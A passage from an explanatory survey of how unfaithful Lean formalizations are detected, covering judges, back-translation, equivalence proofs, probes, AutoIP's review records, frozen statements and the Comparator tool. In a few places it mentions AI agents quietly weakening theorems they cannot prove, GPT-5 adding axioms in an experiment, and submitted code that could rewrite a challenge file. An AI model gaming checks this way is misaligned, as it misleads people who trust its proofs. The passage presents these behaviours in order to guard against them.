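- each formal statement matches its sentence;
- every claim in the source appears in the translation;
- the conclusion follows.

The loop revises whatever fails, up to five times, and stops as soon as everything passes.

One of their theorems bounds the effect of an extra check. Suppose that, out of 1,000 problems, a loop returns 700 correct translations and 100 wrong ones that pass all its checks. Now add a judge that rejects 5% of the correct translations and misses 73% of the wrong ones. Between 73 and 135 wrong translations will then pass. The minimum is the 73 that the judge misses. The maximum is the original 100 plus 35, because each of the 35 correct translations that the judge rejects could be replaced by a later, wrong one. So an extra check can make the results worse, but only by rejecting correct translations.

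The theorem assumes that both loops receive the same sequence of drafts. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, an extra check changes the feedback and therefore the drafts.

A second theorem is that the loop can spoil a correct first draft only if some check wrongly rejects it. This happened when the system translated e-SNLI, a set of inferences about everyday sentences, into Isabelle. Human annotators found that the first draft was correct but rejected in 24% of problems. Revision repaired a wrong draft in 16% of problems and spoiled a correct one in 8%.

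These theorems are useful only to someone who knows the judges' error rates, which vary widely. The judge that compares statements with sentences missed 9.8% of the faults on miniF2F but 73.3% on ProofNet. When Xu and colleagues removed this judge, the share of ProofNet problems with a wrong translation that passed the remaining checks rose from 9.0% to 15.2%. Both figures are probably too low, because another language model was used to identify wrong translations, and it missed 72.1% of the faults on ProofNet.

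### Translating the statement back

Back-translation turns the formal statement into ordinary language so that a person or a model can compare it with the source. It works best if the translator has not seen the source, because otherwise the translation may repeat the source's wording regardless of what the Lean code means. It helps readers who know mathematics but not Lean, and a missing hypothesis can stand out when the two English statements are side by side.

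Translating a formal statement back into English can also hide a fault. The weakened dimension lemma's hypothesis, `finrank U < finrank V`, naturally translates as "the dimension of U is less than the dimension of V", which is also the hypothesis of the informal lemma. This translation uses the ordinary meaning of "dimension" and omits the convention that an infinite dimension counts as 0. A safe translation would have to include the convention, as in "the dimension of U is less than that of V, where infinite-dimensional spaces have dimension 0". To write it, the translator has to know every junk value in the statement, which is the knowledge the reader was missing.

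*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) describes a system in which a model formalizes the source, translates the result into English, and formalizes that English again. A solver then checks whether the two formal versions are equivalent. If they are not, the system looks for the step that went wrong and repairs only that one. But agreement is weak evidence when every step makes the same mistake. With the dimension lemma, `finrank` would become "dimension" and then `finrank` again, so the two formal versions would agree.

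Mohammad and Sheikh also tried back-translation on their altered Mathlib statements. When they allowed false alarms on 3% of the faithful statements, back-translation caught 58.9% of the altered ones and a language-model judge caught 63.3%. Both methods did worst on statements with altered types, catching 40% and 42% of them. This fits the problem with `finrank`, since English rarely mentions types either.

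Ordinary errors in the translation back into English seem to be less common. Experts reviewed 1,155 steps of student proofs that *LeanSide* (2026) had translated into Lean and back. They found 40 unfaithful steps, of which the translation into English caused only four. But Bastounis and colleagues point out that somebody has to check the back-translation too, which is the original problem in reverse.

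### Proving two formal statements equivalent

If a trusted formal version already exists, Lean can do the comparison. A procedure named BEq tries to derive each statement from the other, and if both proofs succeed, the statements are equivalent. Because both statements are in Lean, the proofs must account for any junk values.

Zhang and colleagues used BEq to compare 40 expert-confirmed translations with 183 other accepted translations of the same statements. BEq proved 113 pairs equivalent, 105 of them with a single Lean search command. It succeeded on every pair written in essentially the same way, but on only 67 of the 137 pairs written differently. The other 70 may also be equivalent, because a failed search means only that the prover found no proof in the time allowed.

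The method needs a correct reference. If the reference for Axler's exercise were ProofNet's version, which covers only complex scalars, a correct translation that covered both real and complex scalars might fail the test.

Equivalence can also be too generous, because any two provable theorems count as equivalent. BEq therefore requires each proof to use the statement it starts from. Even so, two statements can be equivalent by a real argument when one is less useful than the other. Take the repaired dimension lemma as the reference and the weakened one as the candidate:

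1. The reference implies the candidate, because it covers every case that the candidate covers.
2. For the other direction, suppose V is infinite-dimensional. Choose a subspace W of V with exactly one more dimension than U.
3. The candidate applies to U and W. It gives a nonzero vector in W that is orthogonal to U, and this vector is also in V.

A prover that found this argument would certify the two lemmas as equivalent, even though the weakened one does not apply directly to an infinite-dimensional V.

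### Testing consequences instead

Usually there is no trusted formal version to compare a candidate formal statement with. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh instead use *probes*, small claims that should or should not follow from the informal statement. One language model writes the probes in English and another translates them into Lean. A prover then tries to derive each probe from the candidate.

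The method makes a faulty copy of the informal statement, for example by dropping a hypothesis, and uses claims that distinguish the copy from the original as probes. For the theorem about uniform continuity on a closed interval, one such probe is the false claim that 1/x is uniformly continuous between 0 and 1, which follows only if the word "closed" is missing. If the prover can derive that claim from the candidate, the candidate is wrong.

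The method caught 89.6% of the altered statements with a 3.0% false-alarm rate, while a language-model judge caught 63.3%. This comparison favors the method because the faults in the test set came from the same kind of mechanical rules that it uses to design its probes. A better test used 384 statements that an AI system had translated. The method's agreement with experts was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's agreement with experts was 0.58, and the experts' agreement with each other was 0.81.

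The example with 1/x works because the faulty candidate is false and so has false consequences. A candidate that is true but too weak is harder to catch. The extreme value theorem with its quantifiers swapped, for example, is true but trivial. Every probe that follows from the real theorem is also true, so a strong enough prover could prove it from Mathlib alone, and the trivial version would pass every probe.

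The method can catch such a candidate only because its prover, which has 30 seconds and limited tactics, often fails to prove a probe without a useful starting point. These failures also caused 63% of the false alarms on the AI-translated statements. Mohammad and Sheikh suggest using a stronger prover to reduce false alarms, but that could make weak candidates harder to detect.

They call their method a certifier and prove that if each probe has probability at least α of exposing a given fault, then (1/α)·log(1/δ) independent probes will expose it with probability at least 1 − δ. They estimate α = 0.31 for altered types, so 15 probes should expose such a fault with at least 99% probability. In the experiments, the method caught 66% of these faults.

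The theorem assumes that the prover never fails on a probe it could in principle settle. Allowing for failures lowers the guarantee to 1 − δ − kη, where k is the number of probes and η is the failure rate. With the paper's figures of k = 32 and η = 0.07, kη is 2.24 and the guarantee falls below zero. The estimate of α is also an average, and some faults may be undetectable with any available probe. For example, if the translator writes `finrank` for "dimension" in both the probes and the candidate, the mistake may never show. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem.

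### Is faithful translation undecidable?

Bastounis and colleagues argue that no algorithm could translate mathematics faithfully in every case. They claim that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is even harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop and which no algorithm can solve.

In one example, a textbook lists all polynomials with integer coefficients in a fixed number of variables. Its author picks one, p, and defines m as the least natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(m + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

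The algebra is trivial, but r makes sense only if m exists. For the polynomial x + y − n, it does not, because x = n and y = 0 is a solution for every n. Here is a shortened version of a Lean translation that Bastounis and colleagues give for this polynomial:

```
def NoSolution (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∀ x y : ℕ, x + y ≠ n

noncomputable def m : ℕ := sInf {n | NoSolution n}

noncomputable def r : ℚ := 1 / (m + 1)

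theorem square_r : (r + 1) ^ 2 = r ^ 2 + 2 * r + 1 := by ring
```

Lean accepts this. The set is empty, so `sInf` returns its junk value 0, which makes r equal to 1. Translating the statement back into English would not expose the problem, because the obvious English for `m` is "the least n for which the equation has no solution", which implies that such an n exists.

Bastounis and colleagues prove that, with at least nine unknowns x₁, …, xₖ, no algorithm can decide for every polynomial on the list whether m exists. The proof uses a known theorem that turns any program into a polynomial p such that p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has a solution exactly when the program halts on input n. So m exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input.

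Even a machine that could answer every halting question would not be enough. It could test the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on until it found one on which the program runs forever, but if the program halts on every input, the search would never end. Bastounis and colleagues add more alternating layers of "for all" and "there exists" to the definition of m to get problems that ever stronger machines of this kind cannot solve. This is what they mean by calling faithful translation "harder than any computational problem".

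The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion about translation depends on a further assumption. They require a trustworthy translator to produce a faithful translation when m exists and to refuse when it does not. A translator could instead make the existence of m part of the claim:

```
theorem square_r' : ∃ (m : ℕ) (r : ℚ), IsLeast {n | NoSolution n} m ∧
    r = 1 / (m + 1) ∧ (r + 1) ^ 2 = r ^ 2 + 2 * r + 1 := by
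  sorry
```

This statement is true if m exists and false if it does not. The translator does not have to know which, just as someone can translate the Riemann hypothesis into Lean without knowing whether it is true. The formal version records what the textbook's author took for granted, and nobody can prove it without showing that m exists. This holds even if, as Bastounis and colleagues might reply, a sentence about a nonexistent number is meaningless rather than false.

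The result is also about the worst case. It rules out a single algorithm that is right about every polynomial, but it doesn't show how often a translator will fail on the theorems people write. Provers face a similar limit, since no algorithm can decide every mathematical statement, and they still prove a great many theorems. The limit also doesn't explain common faults in formal statements, such as a dropped hypothesis or a natural number that should have been an integer, which people can notice without solving an undecidable problem.

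The example resembles a real difficulty with open problems, where nobody may know whether the object exists. A conjecture about the density of a set, for instance, assumes that the density exists, but the formal statement will compile in Lean even if it doesn't.

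## How people review formal statements

Someone still has to read a formal statement and decide whether it means what was intended. How long this takes depends partly on how the project arranges its files. Clason and colleagues organized AutoIP, their library on inverse problems, so that a reviewer never has to read a proof.

### One file for each statement

AutoIP follows an ordinary LaTeX document, the *blueprint*. Each definition, lemma and theorem in the blueprint has its own Lean file, the *specification*, which contains the formal version of that item and no other statements. A reviewer compares the blueprint item with its specification.

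For example, a single lemma specifies Tikhonov regularization, R_α, by stating that x = R_α y if and only if (K\*K + αI)x = K\*y. A reviewer can easily recognize the equation on the right in Lean, but checking the left side requires following the Lean name for R_α back to its definition.

Each item has a record of whether the two versions were judged to match, and whether an author or an AI agent made that judgement. The record also stores hashes (short fingerprints of a text) of both versions and of everything they depend on. If any of these texts changes, the record expires and the item needs a new reading. For instance, the record of every theorem that uses the Moore–Penrose inverse expires if its definition changes, but shortening a proof doesn't affect any records. When Clason and colleagues reorganized the library, they used the records to find which statements to read again. However,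 a record can't show that the first reading was right.

AutoIP also lets most files use a definition from another file only through a short list of proved properties, so they can't depend on incidental details of its implementation.

AI agents have reviewed all of the roughly 200 items. The human authors have reviewed all 22 definitions that construct a new object, but only 25 of the 73 theorems. Of the 29 definitions that no author has reviewed, 14 cite Mathlib and 15 define a property, such as "x is a minimum-norm solution".

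A person should also read the 15 that define properties. The faulty definitions of "odd coefficients" and "polynomial growth" in *Formal Conjectures* were of this kind, and both spoiled the theorems that used them.

### What the AI reviewers found

AutoIP's first layout put several items in the same file, as Mathlib does, and reviewers had to work out which formal statements to compare with which informal ones. Claude Opus 5 reviewed that version and judged 17 of its 224 items to be mismatches. After AutoIP moved to one file per statement, Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed it in three rounds of 205 to 229 items each and found one mismatch in total.

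Clason and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the new layout, but acknowledge that the change of model may also have contributed. Repairs to the library between the reviews could also explain some of it. Running the newer model on the old files would have helped separate these causes. The figures also don't show how many real mismatches either model missed.

AI reviewers disagreed much more about code quality, which includes naming, generality and documentation. GPT-5.6 Sol raised about 300 objections to the library. Claude Opus 5, which had written the code, acted on slightly more than half and rejected the rest. It then reviewed the revised code in a separate session, against the same criteria, and raised more than 450 new objections.

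These objections do not mean the theorems were wrong. Code quality matters mainly to people who want to build on a library. Avigad and colleagues describe a sphere-packing project whose team found cleaning up AI-generated code more trouble than starting again.

### A definition with the wrong shape

An AI review also accepted AutoIP's first definition of the Moore–Penrose inverse. For an operator T and data y, this inverse gives the *minimum-norm solution*, the shortest x among those that bring Tx as close as possible to y. In infinite dimensions, some y have no such x.

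The first blueprint had no separate definition of the inverse. One theorem introduced it as a linear map, and the next described it as the minimum-norm solution. The agents worked from the second description, which does not mention linearity. With real scalars and different names, their definition was:

```
noncomputable def mpInverse (T : X →L[ℝ] Y) (y : Y) : X :=
  if h : ∃ x, IsMinimumNorm T y x then h.choose else 0
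```

This returns the minimum-norm solution if there is one, and the junk value 0 otherwise. As a result, the function is not linear on the whole space. Let T divide the n-th entry of a square-summable sequence by n:

1. Take y = (1, 1/2, 1/3, …). Solving Tx = y would require x = (1, 1, 1, …), which is not square-summable. There is no minimum-norm solution, so the function returns 0.
2. Take e = (1, 0, 0, …). The function returns 0 for e − y as well, for the same reason.
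3. The two inputs add up to e, for which the function returns e. A linear function would have to return 0 + 0 = 0.

It was defensible for the AI review to accept the definition, because the definition gives the right answer wherever the inverse exists. But the definition makes later mistakes easy. On paper, the inverse sends y to 0 only if y is orthogonal to the range of T. The formal function also sends the y in step 1 to 0, so a translator who forgets to restrict y to the proper domain gets a false theorem.

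The blueprint now defines the inverse in one place, as a linear map with a stated domain and no value outside it, and the formal definition follows the blueprint. Both of the original informal theorems were correct, so a careful mathematician reading the blueprint would have had no reason to object. But the agents needed the definition to specify what kind of object the inverse is.

### Approval before the proof

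Clason and colleagues reviewed most statements after the agents had proved them. This way they avoided reading statements that the agents later discarded, but no one noticed the awkward inverse until much of the library depended on it.

In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Scott Armstrong (2026) describes the opposite order. He formalizes research papers with one AI agent that coordinates up to 12 others. Formalizing a well-known theorem about the Navier–Stokes equations took about 48 hours and 414,000 lines. The agents first map the proof as a graph of which statements depend on which. They then write the most important statements in Lean and "freeze" them, so that no agent can change them while working on the proofs.

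Clason and colleagues studied the instructions Armstrong gives his agents. They report that the author approves these key statements before any proof work starts, and must approve a new version if one turns out to be wrong. Freezing the approved statements prevents an agent from quietly weakening a theorem it cannot prove. An instruction alone may not be enough, since GPT-5 added axioms in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

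Armstrong's agents also have to account for every hypothesis in a formal statement. Each must come from the informal text, set up the types, or be a correction that the author has approved. Suppose a translator formalizes "every prime above 2 is odd" and adds the hypothesis p = 5. A non-vacuity test would accept the formal statement, since p = 5 satisfies the hypotheses and p = 7 does not. Tracing the hypotheses would expose the added one, because p = 5 has no source in the text.

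In the reverse case, a non-vacuity test exposed AutoIP's misleading convergence theorem, but tracing would have missed the problem because the theorem's hypothesis came straight from the textbook. Neither method catches the weakened dimension lemma.

*PaperFormalizer* (Blanchet, 2026) describes a system that involves the author throughout. If a statement has more than one reading, the system stops and asks which one the author meant. It also proposes each repair to the author, who can accept, decline or redirect it. This should prevent silent repairs, and it could settle ambiguities like those in Erdős's problems while the person who posed the problem is still available. But the proposals are in ordinary mathematical language, so an author who doesn't read Lean has to trust that the code matches them.

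### Human and AI review of libraries

Most projects take many of their definitions from a library, so they also depend on that library's reviewers. Human reviewers check every contribution to Mathlib for the correctness of its statements and the quality of its proofs. This review is slow, but Xena's post on Lean-checked proofs treats the result as trustworthy.

In Tau Ceti, the library that contains the formal classification of finite simple groups, AI systems both write and review the code. People write roadmaps, which set out what to formalize, and rubrics, which list what the AI reviewers should look for, including misformalizations and vacuous statements. A reviewer can approve a contribution, request changes or block it. People can report problems in the code, but AI systems fix them.

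Tau Ceti's developers describe AI-written definitions as "a priori, untrustworthy". They expect trust to grow as contributors prove more theorems about those definitions and connect them to other parts of mathematics. This check works when a faulty definition makes an expected theorem false. For example, anyone who tried to prove Gromov's theorem with the faulty definition of polynomial growth would have been unable to prove one direction. The check works less well when a fault makes later theorems easier to prove, or when an AI system adjusts a later theorem to fit the faulty definition.

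The file that states the classification theorem imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, which are difficult for a person to read in full. Far fewer of those lines contain the definitions that matter.

Mathlib's review cannot stop people or AI systems from misapplying a sound definition, as AutoIP's agents did with `finrank`. AutoIP is a compromise between the two libraries. People compare the statements with their sources but don't have to read the proofs.

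### Checking a proof against a trusted file

When a person has approved a statement, Lean's comparator tool can confirm that a submitted proof establishes that statement and not an altered one. The documentation for Lean's *Comparator* explains how. Someone the reader trusts writes a *challenge* file, which contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. The prover submits a *solution* file with the same theorem and a complete proof. The tool then works in four steps:

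1. It builds both files in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the submitted code can do to the computer.
2. It checks that the theorem, and every definition the theorem uses, is the same in both files.
3. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
4. It runs the proof through Lean's kernel again.

The sandbox matters because Lean code can run other programs while it compiles. Someone who has already compiled the solution outside the sandbox can't rely on the result, because its code may have rewritten the challenge file. To guard against kernel bugs, The Lean Language Reference recommends an option that checks the proof with several independently written kernels.

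All of this depends on the challenge being correct. If it contained the vacuous FormalMATH theorem about divisors, a solution that exploited the contradiction in the theorem's hypotheses would pass all four steps.

Challenges that leave a definition for the solver to fill in need even more care. Here is one that asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true:

```
def Answer : Prop := sorry

theorem settle : RiemannHypothesis ↔ Answer := by
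  sorry
```

The intended answer is `True` or `False`, but a solver can define `Answer` as `RiemannHypothesis`, which makes the theorem trivial. The documentation therefore requires an additional check of such solutions, by a person if necessary.

A good challenge file can make a long proof much easier to assess. The project *erdos-unit-distance-comparator* has one for a theorem that refutes a form of Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The theorem is that for every C > 0, there are arbitrarily large n for which some n points in the plane have more than n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs at distance 1. The challenge file imports only Mathlib, defines the number of such pairs and states the theorem, so a reviewer doesn't need to read anything else in the project.

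A reviewer of that file should check what "distance" means, because the theorem would be easy with the sup distance that Mathlib uses on `Fin 2 → ℝ`. If half the points are on the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1) and the other half are on the segment from (1, 0) to (1, 1), every point in one half is at sup distance 1 from every point in the other. That gives n²/4 pairs, far more than the theorem requires for large n. It doesn't matter whether the definition counts each pair once or twice, because the theorem covers every C, and a slightly larger C makes up for the factor of 2.

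Authors can also write a challenge file after finishing a proof. In a Zulip Chat Archive discussion, one Lean user argued that this is still worthwhile because it gives readers a statement that is easy to inspect. Palomar's *Registry of Lean-verified mathematics* publishes the exact statement of each result it checks, along with the libraries used and the reviewers' comments. Visitors can limit their search to results that use only Mathlib.

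### What each practice misses

The table below compares these practices with the tests from the previous two sections, for a project that applies each test or reading once, before proof work starts. "Partly" means that the outcome depends on the case or on the reviewer's knowledge.

| Practice | Statement changed after approval | Contradictory hypotheses | Extra hypothesis that can hold | Part of the conclusion missing | Junk value narrows a hypothesis | Faulty definition |
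|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator with a trusted challenge | Catches | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Freezing approved statements | Prevents | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Records that expire | Catches | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Tracing each hypothesis to the source | Misses | Partly | Catches | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Non-vacuity witnesses | Misses | Catches | Misses | Misses | Misses | Partly |
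| Test lemmas for definitions | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Partly |
| Counterexample search | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Partly |
| Language-model judge | Misses | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Back-translation | Misses | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Expert reading of the statement and its definitions | Misses | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

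The first three practices protect a judgement somebody has already made, so they are only as reliable as that judgement. The last three can in principle catch any fault in the original statement, but they are fallible. For example, a person or model has to know the convention behind a junk value to notice that it narrows a hypothesis.

### Reading a new AI-proved theorem

A mathematician can learn to read Lean statements without learning to write proofs. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor (2026), in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, describe a game that their group used for practice. A language model gives two Lean versions of a theorem, one of them with a subtle error, and the players have to find it. For the inequality √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2, a faulty version might be:

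```
theorem sqrt_mul_le (a b : ℝ) (ha : 0 ≤ a) (hb : 0 ≤ b) :
    √(a * b) ≤ a + b / 2 := by
  sorry
```

The missing parentheses mean that only b is divided by 2. The theorem is still true, but it is weaker than the original.

Someone who wants to know what a newly announced Lean proof establishes can proceed as follows:

1. **Write down the claim first.** List its hypotheses and conclusion from the paper before opening the Lean file, and note which special cases it should cover.
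2. **Find the main formal theorem.** Make sure that it corresponds to the paper's main result and not to a corollary or an intermediate step.
3. **List the definitions it depends on.** Separate those in Mathlib from new ones, and find out who has read the new ones. If there are too many to read, look for proved properties that determine the objects completely.
4. **Compare in both directions.** Every formal hypothesis needs a source in the paper, and every part of the paper's conclusion needs a formal counterpart.
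5. **Look up the conventions.** For each library function, find out what it returns when the ordinary value is undefined or infinite. Then try cases such as 0, the empty set and an infinite-dimensional space.
6. **Ask for a nontrivial example** that satisfies all the hypotheses.
7. **Check the proof with comparator**, or find an independent party who has done so. This can take a powerful computer. The author of the Xena post ran out of memory when compiling Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.
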